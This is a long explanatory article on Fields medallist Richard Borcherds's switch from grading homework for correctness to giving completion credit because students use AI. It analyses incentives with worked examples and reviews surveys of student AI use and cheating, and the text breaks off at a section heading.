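# Richard Borcherds's decision to stop grading homework for correctness because of AI

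## What Borcherds changed and what he said

Richard Borcherds, a mathematics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has stopped grading homework for correctness. His students now get credit for handing it in on time, and most of their grade comes from supervised, in-person exams without electronic devices. He made the change because of generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude. He says its use on homework is widespread and he has no easy way to tell which work is a student's own. The story reached the national press on 25 October 2026, and by the end of the month technology sites, a Greek news site and a Chinese one had run versions of it.

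Much of that attention comes from who Borcherds is. In 1998 he won the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years to at most four mathematicians under 40. It is often compared to the Nobel Prize, as in the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*. Borcherds won largely for proving the "monstrous moonshine" conjecture, which links the monster, a gigantic finite group of symmetries, to the j-function, a classical object in number theory. The first hint of a link was that the smallest space on which the monster acts non-trivially has 196,883 dimensions, one less than 196,884, a coefficient of the j-function. Borcherds's 1992 proof used new kinds of algebra that he had introduced.

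None of that is evidence about homework, of course. It does explain why a change to one professor's marking scheme made the papers.

### What homework is for, and who marks it

Instructors of university mathematics courses in the United States usually assign weekly problem sets. Students have several days to write out their calculations or proofs, and a grader then checks them. Graders are mostly graduate students or strong undergraduates paid by the department (the University of California calls them "readers"). They follow each argument, take off points where it goes wrong and, ideally, write a note explaining why. In a large class, the instructor may see very little of this work.

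Homework under this arrangement gives students practice and measures their ability, since the points count toward the course grade. In *Using Real Intelligence With Artificial Intelligence*, a Santa Clara University handout, the instructor urges students to use homework to learn the concepts behind the material and to get better at working things out without AI, because they will need that skill in exams. AI undermines this practice only when students let it do the work for them, but it directly undermines the measurement, because a perfect problem set no longer shows that the student who submitted it can solve the problems.

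Instructors commonly treat homework in one of three ways, and much of the press coverage blurs them. Grading for correctness means giving marks according to whether the answers and arguments are right, so a student who solves six problems out of ten gets about 60 percent. Completion credit means giving marks for handing in the work, so the same student gets full credit however many answers are right. Ungraded homework is practice that earns no marks. The teaching centre at Northern Illinois University suggests it as one response to AI. Instructors would assign regular problem sets, openly present them as practice, and follow them with in-class quizzes to check that students have mastered the material.

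Borcherds stopped grading homework for correctness and now gives credit for completing it. Many headlines wrongly gave the impression that he had stopped grading homework altogether. In practice, he now uses exams instead of homework to measure learning, and the completion credit is a small reward for doing the practice.

### His reasons

Most of what Borcherds has said publicly about homework appears in a New York Post story by Zain Khan, which quotes his remarks to the California Post, its sister paper. A member of the forum Free Republic reposted the story the day it came out, in *UC Berkeley professor refuses to grade his students' homework* (Libloather, 2026).

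He starts from the claim that student use of AI for homework is "now widespread". None of the reports gives a figure for his own classes. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, because grading for correctness would still work tolerably well if only one student in fifty used AI.

Borcherds told the California Post that marks for correct answers add "a huge incentive" for students to use AI instead of doing the work themselves. Students who want to save time have a reason to use AI under any marking scheme, and they still get full completion credit for pasting in its answers. But they no longer score higher than a classmate who struggled through alone and got four problems wrong.

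His complaint that grading for correctness "penalizes students for honesty" refers to that classmate. It's a point about fairness, because honest students would be at a disadvantage even if grading had no effect on who used AI.

He also thinks paying graders to evaluate AI's answers wastes time and money. A student who didn't write a proof learns nothing from a grader's note on a gap in it. For students who did write their own, though, that note may be the most useful feedback they get all week, and they lose it if graders stop checking answers. Borcherds may have found another way to give them feedback, such as posting solutions, but the reports don't cover this.

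Borcherds told the California Post that he knows of "no easy way" to distinguish a person's work from AI's, so graders can't easily save the old system by refusing to give marks for AI's work. He said AI used to make a few characteristic errors that sometimes revealed its use, but it has improved and now rarely makes obvious mistakes. His explanation fits mathematics well, because the revealing error used to be a particular sort of wrong argument, and a correct solution to a standard exercise contains much less evidence of who wrote it.

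His remaining reason concerns exams. Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating* reports that he told the New York Post online exams are "now a waste of time" because several students just use AI to answer the questions. He cannot tell which students do it, but he notices that "the average score increases a lot in online exams".

This is the only evidence of AI use that he offers from his own teaching. It doesn't depend on recognizing AI-written answers, because an instructor who can't identify a single one can still see a whole class do suspiciously well. But Borcherds gave no scores, and students at home may also have help from notes, textbooks and each other. "Several" students using AI may also be too few to raise the average much. In a class of 40 with an average of 60 out of 100, the average would rise by only five points if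 five students who would have scored 60 got full marks instead. If the average really rises a lot, then either more than several students use AI or something else is helping them. The evidence is also limited to exams, and AI use could be more or less common on homework, where students have days to work and less at stake per problem.

Borcherds has acknowledged that completion credit is "not a very good system" but has no better alternative at the moment, according to the Newsweek article *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026). He is confident about what is wrong with grading for correctness, but he does not claim that students learn more under completion credit.

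Each of his reasons also supports ungraded homework at least as strongly as completion credit, since ungraded homework would leave no marks to gain by using AI and nothing for graders to score. The natural argument for keeping some credit is that many students won't do problems that count for nothing, so a few marks for handing in the work would lead to much more practice. Borcherds may well think this, but the press didn't report it among his reasons.

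### How the story spread

Two newspapers seem to have spoken to Borcherds, the California Post and Berkeley's student newspaper, the Daily Californian. Khan's story for the New York Post followed on 25 October. Greenwood's article appeared the next day, as did The Yeshiva World's short item *AI TAKES OVER HOMEWORK*, which described the role of supervised exams in his grading. Tom's Hardware, a site about computer components, covered the story on 27 October. IT之家's *菲尔兹奖得主取消计分作业* (2026) reported it to Chinese readers on 28 October, and the technology site TechRadar published Cawley (2026), *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*, on 31 October.

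Borcherds also said that if AI keeps improving at its present rate, in a few years there will be "nothing human mathematicians can do" that AI doesn't do better. Greenwood reports that five years ago he thought mathematics was relatively safe from AI, and that he no longer knows what to tell students who are considering it as a career. The trouble with homework looks minor by comparison, and he seems to agree. According to IT之家, he said he would be very relieved if harder grading turned out to be the worst thing AI did.

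It is unclear which publication first reported Borcherds's forecast about mathematicians. Greenwood credits "The Inc.", possibly the American business magazine Inc., for both the forecast and the report that students get credit for completing homework on time. But Madata.GR's *Καθηγητής στο Μπέρκλεϊ σταμάτησε να βαθμολογεί εργασίες λόγω τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) traces his pessimistic forecast about AI to an interview with the Daily Californian.

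The Greek news site is probably a good source here, even though it was working from another Greek news site. Its article follows Khan's story almost paragraph by paragraph, so the credit to the student newspaper very likely comes from the Post. The Post had its own quotations from Borcherds and little reason to credit another paper with a remark unless that paper had got it first. Most likely, Borcherds made the forecast to the Daily Californian and Inc., if Greenwood does mean Inc., passed it on. (Newsweek discloses that its staff used an in-house AI assistant to produce the article, but it is unclear whether that had anything to do with the odd credit.) The source of the remarks about incentives and honesty is clearer, since Khan, Greenwood and The Yeshiva World all attribute them to the California Post.

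The many articles therefore add very little corroboration, because they appear to rest on two newspapers' conversations with one man, Borcherds. Newsweek asked him for comment, but its article contains no reply.

The wording got stronger as the story spread. Khan's opening sentence accurately says that Borcherds no longer grades homework "for correctness", but the headline above it says he refuses to grade homework at all. Tom's Hardware announced that he "ends graded homework", and the Chinese headline makes the same claim. These headlines are wrong, because Borcherds still gives credit for homework and students still have to do something to earn it. Khan also writes that the credit is "primarily" for completion, so correctness may still count a little.

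Press coverage also exaggerated his claim about students. Borcherds called AI use on homework widespread and said that "several" students used AI in online exams. The College Fix's *UC Berkeley math professor no longer grades homework over students' AI use* (2026) summarizes him as believing that "they are all using" it. The Yeshiva World blames ChatGPT in its headline, though he doesn't name it in any of the remarks the press quoted.

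These slips matter to anyone comparing Borcherds's change with others. A mathematics professor at Caltech no longer grades homework, according to ponder's *I went to a math class at Caltech*. The two policies may differ, though a reader who knew only the headlines would think they were the same. Students who earn no marks for homework face a different choice from students who get full marks for handing in anything, so results from one policy won't necessarily apply to the other.

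### Berkeley's rule on AI

Berkeley lets individual professors such as Borcherds set their own policies on AI because it judged AI-detection software too unreliable to adopt across the campus, The Yeshiva World reports. IT之家 adds that professors must state their rules in the syllabus.

The Daily Californian (2026) compared the AI rules in a sample of Berkeley classes and found that they varied. All the humanities classes in the sample prohibited AI. The only two classes that encouraged it were advanced courses in bioengineering and chemical engineering. The paper counted mathematics under engineering, so the breakdown gives little idea of what Borcherds's own colleagues do. It also quoted Neuscamman, who made an argument similar to Borcherds's, that AI makes it more important for the structure of a course to reward the right style of studying.

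Instructors in some parts of Berkeley aren't entirely free to set their own rules on AI. In May 2026 the law school adopted a policy that bars students from using AI in exams, for translation, or to conceptualize, outline, draft, revise or edit class work. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor who helped write the policy, compares AI to a calculator in the hands of a second grader, who has to learn the basics first. The comparison comes from a New York Times column by Andrew Ross Sorkin, which TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026) reproduces in part.

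To enforce a ban like the law school's, someone has to find out whether students used AI. Borcherds thinks this is close to hopeless for mathematics homework, so he has instead reduced what students can gain by using AI. An instructor could do both, forbidding AI and giving credit for completion. It is unclear from the reports whether Borcherds forbids AI on homework.

### What is not public

None of the coverage identifies the courses in which he made the change or gives its date. The courses could matter a great deal, because graduate students in algebraic geometry would probably do the problems without credit, while first-year calculus students might need it to keep them working. "Now", in late October 2026, might mean that he made the change that semester or some time before.

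The weight of homework in the final grade is also unknown. At 5 percent, completion credit would be a small incentive that affects few students' grades. At 30 percent, every student who submits the work would receive that full share, and the exams would have to distinguish between students within the rest of the grade. Reporters used the words "largely" and "primarily" to describe the role of the exams, which could fit either weight. It's also unclear what counts as complete. An instructor could accept anything a student submits or require a serious attempt at every problem, in which case a grader would still have to check the work.

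The most important gap is that Borcherds has published no comparison of exam scores before and after the change, no record of how many students hand in homework under each system, and no numbers to support his remark about online exams. In-person exams without devices would work well for such a comparison, since students can't use AI to inflate their scores. He would need similar exams and similar students in both periods, and preferably another section of the same course that still graded homework for correctness. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell from his classes whether students practise more honestly or just practise less when right answers no longer earn marks.

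## Why grades might push students towards AI

Borcherds has given his reasons only in remarks to reporters, but they fit together into an argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Students care about marks, and the marks they expect affect how they do their homework.
2. AI scores higher on homework than many students would score alone.
3. Graders can't reliably tell AI's work from a student's, so AI's right answers earn full marks.
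4. Students who skip the practice do worse in exams, but some of them expect to lose less there than they gain on homework.
5. Under completion credit, AI's answers earn no more than a student's own, so the gain disappears and the exam loss remains.

If all of that is true, it follows almost directly that grading for correctness gives some students a reason to use AI that completion credit removes. It is much less certain that students would use AI less under completion credit.

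The argument would have been weaker a few years ago. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that before AI, even students who cared only about their grade had to learn something, because a good grade required reading, searching and writing. They were describing essays, but problem sets worked in much the same way. Some students always got their answers elsewhere. *AI, Homework, and the Math Classroom* (2026), a post on a mathematics educator's blog, Math Misery?, lists online services and some private tutors among the older sources, and argues that AI has made answers cheap for everyone.

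### A worked example

Suppose homework counts for 20 percent of a course grade and exams for 80 percent, as in one mathematics course at Dartmouth. The other numbers in this example are invented. A student averages 75 percent on homework working alone and would average 98 percent using AI. Using AI therefore adds 23 points to the homework score and 4.6 points to the course grade.

The student also misses the practice. If that lowers their exam scores by 6 points, their course grade drops by 4.8 points. When homework is graded for correctness, the 4.6 points AI adds to the course grade through homework offset most of that loss, so using AI lowers the grade by only 0.2 points. Under completion credit, the student gets full homework marks either way, so using AI lowers the grade by the full 4.8 points.

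Each lost exam point lowers the course mark by 0.8 points, so losing 4.6 ÷ 0.8 = 5.75 exam points cancels the 4.6-point gain from using AI. When homework is graded for correctness, using AI therefore raises a student's expected course mark if they expect to lose fewer than 5.75 exam points. Under completion credit, using AI never raises the course mark, because it adds nothing to the homework score.

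More generally, let homework make up a share *w* of the grade, with exams making up the rest. If AI would score *A* on the homework and the student would score *S*, AI pays in marks when the expected exam loss is below

*w* × (*A* − *S*) ÷ (1 − *w*).

A student who would get 90 percent without AI has little to gain from using it, and losing 2 points on the exam cancels that gain, while a student who would get 50 percent can lose 12 exam points before the gain is gone. So grading for correctness gives weak students the strongest incentive to use AI, unless skipping the practice costs them far more exam points than it costs other students. Weak students probably also need the practice the most.

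Under the formula, another remedy, milder than Borcherds's, would be to keep marking answers but make them count for less. UC Berkeley's *Course policy* for a mathematics course that follows first-year calculus counts homework for 10 percent of the grade, in-person quizzes for 10 percent and exams for 80 percent. With those weights, if missed practice hurts quizzes and exams equally, the example student's break-even loss falls from 5.75 points to about 2.6. However, the Berkeley and Dartmouth courses both let a strong final exam replace a weaker midterm. A student who skips practice early on can therefore hope to make up some of the lost points later, which makes the expected loss smaller.

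Real gains and losses may differ greatly from the invented ones. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some students in a Carnegie Mellon proof course earlier access to an AI chatbot and a tool that commented on their proofs. Those students scored 2.56 points higher on homework, with no significant difference on the next exam. If homework counted for 20% of the course grade and exams for 80%, that gain would add about half a point to the course grade, and an exam loss of 0.64 points would cancel it. A loss that small would be very hard to detect among 153 students. Copying may also raise homework scores by more than the study found, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to give complete answers and the course let everyone use other resources on homework.

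### Saving time and misjudging exams

AI saves the same amount of time however the instructor marks the homework. If the student would spend five hours a week on it for 12 weeks, and pasting in AI's answers takes almost no time, AI saves 60 hours. Under grading for correctness, the student loses 0.2 course points in exchange, which is a good trade for anyone who doesn't enjoy the work. Under completion credit, the student loses 4.8 points, or one point for every 12.5 hours saved. A student with a job and three other courses might well accept that. *When homework isn't proof of learning*, the Northern Illinois University guide that recommends ungraded practice, also suggests that students with heavy outside demands may use AI to manage their time.

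There is good evidence that students are saving time on mathematics. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. Response times on the platform's placement tests showed a similar but smaller shift when students were unsupervised, and no shift when they were supervised, so it is unlikely that students had simply got faster at word problems. The 26.9 percent figure is an average over students who used AI and students who didn't, so anyone who pasted in every problem probably saved far more than a quarter of their time.

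Students may also misjudge how much they will lose by using AI. Suppose the student in the example expects skipping practice to lower their exam score by 3 points, when it will actually lower it by 6. Under grading for correctness, using AI looks like a gain of 2.2 course points, but the student who does so ends up 0.2 points worse off. If the true loss were 12 exam points, the student would end up 5 course points worse off. Under completion credit, the student would still underestimate the loss, but would expect AI to lower their course grade by 2.4 points, so only the time saved could make it attractive.

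This mistake seems to be common. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research showing that learners who practise with help tend to overestimate their understanding, and an experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI didn't notice that they did worse in a later exam. Psychology research reviewed in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) suggests this happens because students choose comfortable study methods over effective ones and are overconfident about material that feels easy. A clear AI-written proof is comfortable to read, so students may overestimate how well they understand it.

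In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about a technical topic and writing an essay, some with AI and some without, and took a test without AI a week later. The students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9. Those allowed to use AI guessed 3.0, which is about right, so trying AI and then taking a test may correct the error. But AI access helped in this experiment, and most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The six-point loss in the worked example is meant to apply to students who have AI do all the work.

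Some students may not look ahead to the exam. *Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) models a student like this, who values what they produce but not the skill they build. The student can work on a task or delegate it to AI. In the simplest version, where output depends only on effort, effort *x* produces output *x*. The student's payoff from working is *πx* − *x*²/2, where *π* measures how much they care about output and *x*²/2 is the burden of the effort. This payoff is highest at *x* = *π*, where it equals *π*²/2. Delegating gives them AI's output, *y*, with no effort, for a payoff of *πy*. They therefore work only if *π* is at least 2*y*, which means they would produce at least twice as much as AI.

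If more marks for good answers raise *π*, they make students more willing to work, which would count against Borcherds's change, but only where students can outdo AI. Nobody can score twice as much as AI on a problem set where AI gets 98 percent. Short-sighted students will therefore delegate whether they are graded for correctness or completion, because under completion credit the only remaining penalty is an exam they aren't thinking about. Borcherds's change can only work on students who take the exam into account when they do their homework.

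### The same student with ungraded homework

To compare the three rules, suppose a student would score 70 percent in exams with practice and 64 percent without it. If homework earns nothing, exams make up the whole grade, so skipping the practice lowers the student's grade by the full 6 points.

| What the student does | Hours spent | Grading for correctness | Completion credit | Ungraded homework |
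|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the homework alone | 60 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Hands in AI's answers | Almost none | 70.8 | 71.2 | 64.0 |
| Does nothing | None | 51.2 | 51.2 | 64.0 |

*Course grades out of 100. All the scores and hours are invented.*

Ungraded homework gives students no reason to fake anything, because doing nothing earns the same grade as handing in AI's answers. It also makes practice worth slightly more than it is under completion credit, 6 points instead of 4.8. A Math Misery? post recommends ungraded homework on similar grounds. It argues that students mostly want points and teachers want them to learn, so the course should give its points for in-class assessments, where students have to show that they have learned.

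Without any credit, though, many students may not practise at all. A commenter on Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026) argued that students put off optional homework until they have more time, and need marks and deadlines to work regularly. Under completion credit, a student who does nothing loses 20 points for the missing homework, on top of the marks lost in the exam through lack of practice. This gives students a reason to hand something in but doesn't ensure that they do the problems, though some who sit down to get the credit presumably will.

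### How honest students lose

Borcherds's complaint that grading for correctness penalizes honesty is strongest when instructors grade students relative to the class. Suppose the 20 students in a discussion section would each average 75 percent on homework without AI. If ten of them use AI and score 98, the section's average rises to 86.5, which leaves the other ten 11.5 points below average even though their work is no worse.

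The Berkeley course adjusts homework and quiz scores within each section so that students with a strict grader don't suffer. This adjustment can also make an honest student's homework mark depend on how many people in the same section use AI. The course then curves total scores across the whole class, using past years' grades as a reference. If AI raises some students' totals, the instructor is therefore unlikely to give more A's, and some honest students will probably get lower grades.

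Exams can reverse this. If skipping practice lowers exam scores by 6 points, AI users finish 0.2 course points behind honest students. If it lowers them by only 3, AI users finish 2.2 points ahead. In this example, AI users finish ahead only if they lose fewer than 5.75 exam points.

With fixed grade boundaries, an honest student gets the same grade whatever other students do. But that student is harmed later, when an employer or graduate school compares the grade with one earned with AI's help. Completion credit gives everyone who hands in the homework the same mark for it, so differences in their grades come only from the exams.

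### Objections

In the example, a student who submits AI's answers still gets 20 points under completion credit, slightly more than the 19.6 they would get under grading for correctness. This doesn't matter for a student choosing between AI and honest work, since honest work also gets 20 points. But a student who has run out of time may be choosing between AI and submitting nothing, and completion credit does nothing to discourage them from using AI.

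Completion credit does give that student a better option, at least if the instructor accepts rough work. A hurried attempt that gets 30 percent of the answers right earns 6 of 20 points under grading for correctness and all 20 under completion credit. The student can write down what they know and go to bed. Even half an hour of bad mathematics gives them more practice than copying out a perfect solution.

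Completion credit is also unfair to students who do careful work. When homework is graded for correctness, a student who averages 95 percent on it finishes 8 course points ahead of one who averages 55, other things being equal, but under completion credit both get the same homework mark. Careful practice should help in the exam, but a two-hour exam can't test everything that goes into a proof someone worked on for three days, and some careful students work slowly.

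This is a real cost, especially in classes where few students use AI. Where many do, a high homework mark is weak evidence that a student was careful. AI use also limits how much strict grading can motivate students. Davies describes a theoretical paper by Adilov and Cline (2026) in which teachers can't use high grade boundaries to motivate effort because students could cheat with AI.

When homework earns credit for completion, a grader can point out a gap in a proof without taking off points, and the student learns just as much from the note. But a department may not want to pay graders to comment on work that earns full credit anyway. It could pay them to comment on only one problem a week, or only on the work of students who ask.

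Software could do some of this too. The feedback tool in the Carnegie Mellon course commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. Chen and colleagues found that students who sent the chatbot more messages tended to score lower on exams, but they found no such link for the feedback tool. Students chose how much to use each one, so the difference may partly be because struggling students used the chatbot more.

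### What the argument predicts

If marks are a large part of why students use AI, switching to completion credit should lower the share of right answers on homework, because students make more mistakes than AI. Students who struggle in exams should also start to struggle visibly on homework. An instructor could check this by having someone mark a sample of the homework without counting the marks. Scores on supervised exams should rise compared with those in a similar class that still grades homework for correctness.

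If homework stays almost perfect after Borcherds stops grading it for correctness, students are probably still using AI, most likely to save time. If homework and exam scores both fall, students had been working for the marks, and the change has done harm.

If grades push students towards AI, students who had low homework scores before AI should change their behaviour most, because they had the most to gain from it. Courses where homework counts heavily should also see bigger changes than courses where it counts for 5 percent of the grade. In courses with a lot of homework, grades should have risen since 2022 without a matching rise in supervised exam scores. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* reports such a rise in grades at a large Texas university.

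Students will probably hand in less homework if it earns no credit at all. If their exam scores don't fall, the missing homework wasn't teaching them much, but if the scores do fall, the credit was getting them to practise.

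## What surveys say about AI use on homework

Most American and British students now use AI in some way for their courses, so Borcherds is almost certainly right that its use, in this broad sense, is widespread. The surveys give weaker evidence that large numbers of students hand in homework that AI did for them. Far fewer students admit to that, though there are good reasons to think that many who do it won't say so.

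### The study of 95,000 students

Greenwood cites Borcherds's remarks alongside a May 2026 *Science* study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. Greenwood calls the study Cornell research, and one author works there, but the lead author, Igor Chirikov, is at Berkeley.

Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that the students answered in spring 2024, so the data are older than the publication date suggests. Chirikov said the survey already felt like something "from a past life".

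About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and 37 percent used it at least monthly. The University of California's *AI Use at UC* (2024) gives results from the university's own version of the survey that spring. In that version, 4 percent used AI daily, 12 percent several times a week and 21 percent several times a month, which adds up to the same 37 percent. UCLA printed the question, which asked how often students had used tools like ChatGPT during that academic year. The wording included "academic settings" but not homework, so a student who had AI explain a lecture twice a month would give the same answer as one who had it do two problem sets a month.

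Greenwood reports that 9 percent of the students used AI to cheat. According to Kapoor, at least 9 percent of those who used AI did so, or roughly 6 percent of all students. Kapoor is probably right, because about as many UCLA students answered the cheating question as answered one about what they used AI for, which suggests that both questions went only to AI users. Among daily users, 26 percent cheated, compared with 7 percent of monthly users, though Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads to cheating or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

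Students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics cheated more, even though they used AI less. One likely reason is that in spring 2024 chatbots could write a passable essay much more reliably than a correct proof. They have since become very good at standard mathematics exercises, so the difference between subjects may have shrunk or reversed.

### Newer surveys and higher figures

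Surveys from 2025 found much more AI use. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of undergraduates in Britain for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* covers college students, while *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a survey of students from middle school to college for the research organisation RAND. *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'* (Ticong, 2025) covered a poll by the news site Inside Higher Ed in September 2025, and Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) cites the same poll. *The End of Homework?* (Toppo, 2026) gives figures for high school students from the College Board, which runs the SAT.

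| Survey | Date and sample | What students reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* study, in Greenwood | Spring 2024, over 95,000 US undergraduates | Using generative AI at least monthly | 37% |
| College Board, in Toppo | May 2025, US high school students | Using AI for schoolwork | 84% |
| Inside Higher Ed, in Axios | By September 2025, 1,038 US college students | Using generative AI for coursework in the past 12 months | 85% |
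| Gallup | October 2025, 3,801 US college students | Using AI in coursework at least weekly | 57% |
| Schwartz and Diliberti | December 2025, 1,214 US students, aged 12 to 29 | Using AI for homework | 62% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | December 2025, 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates | Ever using AI to prepare assessed work | 94% |

Some of the gap between 37 and 94 percent is probably real growth. In the 2024 survey, 14 percent of UCLA's AI users said they had used it to draft answers to written assignments. UCLA's *Generative AI Use & Perspectives from the Class of 2025* puts the figure at 31 percent of graduating seniors a year later. The two groups aren't quite comparable, but the later survey is better evidence in that about 71 percent of the seniors answered it, compared with 15 percent of the students invited in 2024.

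Much of the remaining gap comes from the questions the surveys asked. Stephenson and Armstrong count students who had *ever* used AI in any of nine ways to prepare assessed work, so the 94 percent includes a student who once asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. Explaining concepts was the most common use, at 61 percent. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work, and 12 percent had included AI's text directly, up from 3 percent two years earlier. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a review of research and university policies, cites this survey as evidence that AI use in assessment is "near-universal", which is true only if asking for an explanation counts as use.

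MeriTalk (2026) reports that, in RAND's surveys, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 percent between May and December 2025. The 62 percent figure includes 12-year-olds as well as college students, so it doesn't measure use among college students alone. According to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026), middle and high school students drove the increase, while use among college students stayed fairly steady.

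Gallup's poll comes closest to covering the kind of homework Borcherds assigns. It found that 60 percent of students used AI daily or weekly to check answers on homework or classroom assignments. Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) indicates that this figure counts only students who use AI. Since 13 percent of students never use AI for schoolwork, the share of all students is about 52 percent.

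Checking answers with AI matters to Borcherds's case even if nobody copies a solution. A student who works through a problem set alone, compares the answers with AI's and fixes the wrong ones has done the practice and may well have learned something from the corrections, but the homework still comes in nearly perfect. If half the class does this, marks for correctness are a poor measure of who could solve the problems unaided.

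### What students won't admit

Students may lie when asked directly whether they cheat, so Chirikov's team used an indirect method. UCLA's report describes the University of California's version, a list experiment. The survey randomly split students into two groups. One group saw three fairly harmless statements, such as having heard classmates mention using AI for assignments. The other saw the same three and a fourth, "I have submitted AI-generated content as my own work in class", with an acknowledgment that this might not be allowed. Students reported only how many statements were true for them, not which ones.

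Random groups should agree with about the same number of the first three statements on average, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share of students who would agree with the fourth. If the averages were 1.40 and 1.49, for example, an estimated 9 percent of students had submitted AI's work.

This calculation gives an impossible result for UCLA. The group with three statements averaged 1.43 and the group with four averaged 1.39, which would mean that minus 3 percent of students had cheated. Chance alone could move the estimate by about six points either way, so the true share could be small but positive, but one campus is too small a sample to measure it.

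In the first group, 8 percent of students said that none of the statements was true for them, compared with 14 percent in the second group, which saw an additional statement about cheating. Adding a statement can't make the other three less true, so honest answers shouldn't produce more zeros, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Most likely, some students answered zero to avoid any association with cheating. If students at other universities did the same, the study's 9 percent is too low. Chirikov also calls the figure conservative, but because it counts only students who recognised that what they had done wasn't allowed.

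The method has produced higher numbers elsewhere. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) compared a list experiment with direct questions among Vietnamese undergraduates. According to the results quoted in the Cheat Sheet's *Research*, 9.6 percent admitted cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, but the list experiment put the share at 23.7 percent. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Jörling and colleagues) estimated unauthorised AI use in exams among 498 students at a European university. Rismanchian and colleagues put the range across the two studies at 20 to 34 percent and note that the figures don't distinguish students who cheated once from those who cheated repeatedly.

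Researchers can avoid relying on students' honesty by watching them, at least on a small scale. Toppo describes an earlier study in which Rismanchian observed 70 undergraduates. More than half of those the researchers saw relying on AI denied using it. If students lied at that rate in an ordinary survey, the true share of AI users would be more than double the reported share, but the sample is too small to justify adjusting survey results in general.

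Students also say they follow AI rules much more often than they think their classmates do. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 78 percent said they always or usually followed the rules, while 80 percent thought their peers did so sometimes at most. These answers can't both be right about the typical student, so students may be hiding their own violations, exaggerating their classmates', or both.

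The Hechinger Report finds a similar gap at the University of Chicago, where 60 percent of 338 undergraduates said they used AI and 90 percent believed that the average student did. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 60 percent of students use AI, the average student does use it and the 90 percent are correct.

Some students admit to breaking rules. Route Fifty reports that at colleges that prohibit AI, 27 percent of students use it weekly. Among nearly 30,000 high school students surveyed by Challenge Success, a school reform project at Stanford, 32.8 percent had used AI as an unauthorised aid in the past month and 32.7 percent had copied someone else's homework. Denise Pope, who co-founded the project, told Toppo that copying was common long before ChatGPT. Homework marks were therefore never a fully reliable measure of what students could do alone, and Borcherds's complaint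 about honest students would have been partly valid in 2015.

### The reasons students give

Among students who use AI at least monthly, 70 percent told Gallup that better grades were a very or extremely important reason for using it. 76 percent said the same of saving time, and 86 percent wanted to understand difficult material. In Britain, 47 percent said that improving the quality of their work made them more likely to use AI, and 45 percent chose saving time.

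These answers show that grades matter to students, but they support Borcherds's point about incentives only weakly. A student who has AI explain integration by parts before an exam also hopes for a better grade. Students who care about grades might still keep using AI after right answers stop earning marks.

Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, told Toppo that in research on cheating, students typically say that an assignment didn't seem worth their time, that they ran out of time, that they felt pressure to perform, or that they got stuck and couldn't get help. Completion credit could help students who are rushed or stuck, but it does nothing for those who think the homework is pointless, and may confirm their opinion. Toppo also reports Reich's view that homework was always fragile because students earned grades for completing it instead of for thinking. Reich was talking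 about schools, but by that reasoning Borcherds has adopted the practice that made homework fragile.

Some students' comments support his point about honesty. One told Stephenson and Armstrong that classmates who used AI in essays were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". But only a few respondents raised this, and only 14 percent said that other students' use of AI made them more likely to use it.

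### Figures for mathematics

There are few figures for mathematics. At Michigan, 60 percent of students said they used AI for "solving quantitative or mathematical problems", but the survey reached them through instructors who had volunteered to pass it on to their classes, and 40 percent of respondents came from the business school. Students who used AI for writing, coding or summarising also reported what they did with it. Among those who used it for coding, 29 percent had it produce complete code. The survey gave no such breakdown for mathematics, so the 60 percent could include anything from checking a sum to copying a whole problem set.

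Records of what students did are more useful here, and the best available belong to McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS. The company supplied the data that showed the 26.9 percent fall in the time college students spent on word problems, and it employs four of the study's five authors. It has a commercial interest in how people judge online homework, but the logs don't depend on anyone's honesty about cheating.

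The fall in times also gives a rough idea of how common copying might be. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight. If copying cut the time on a problem by 90 percent, copying on about 14 percent of attempts would account for the whole fall. If students used AI for only part of the work and halved their time, the share would be about 45 percent. Either would be a lot of AI use. But these are word problems up to the level of college algebra, and Borcherds's students at Berkeley write proofs, which is a rather different task.

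### One class at Berkeley

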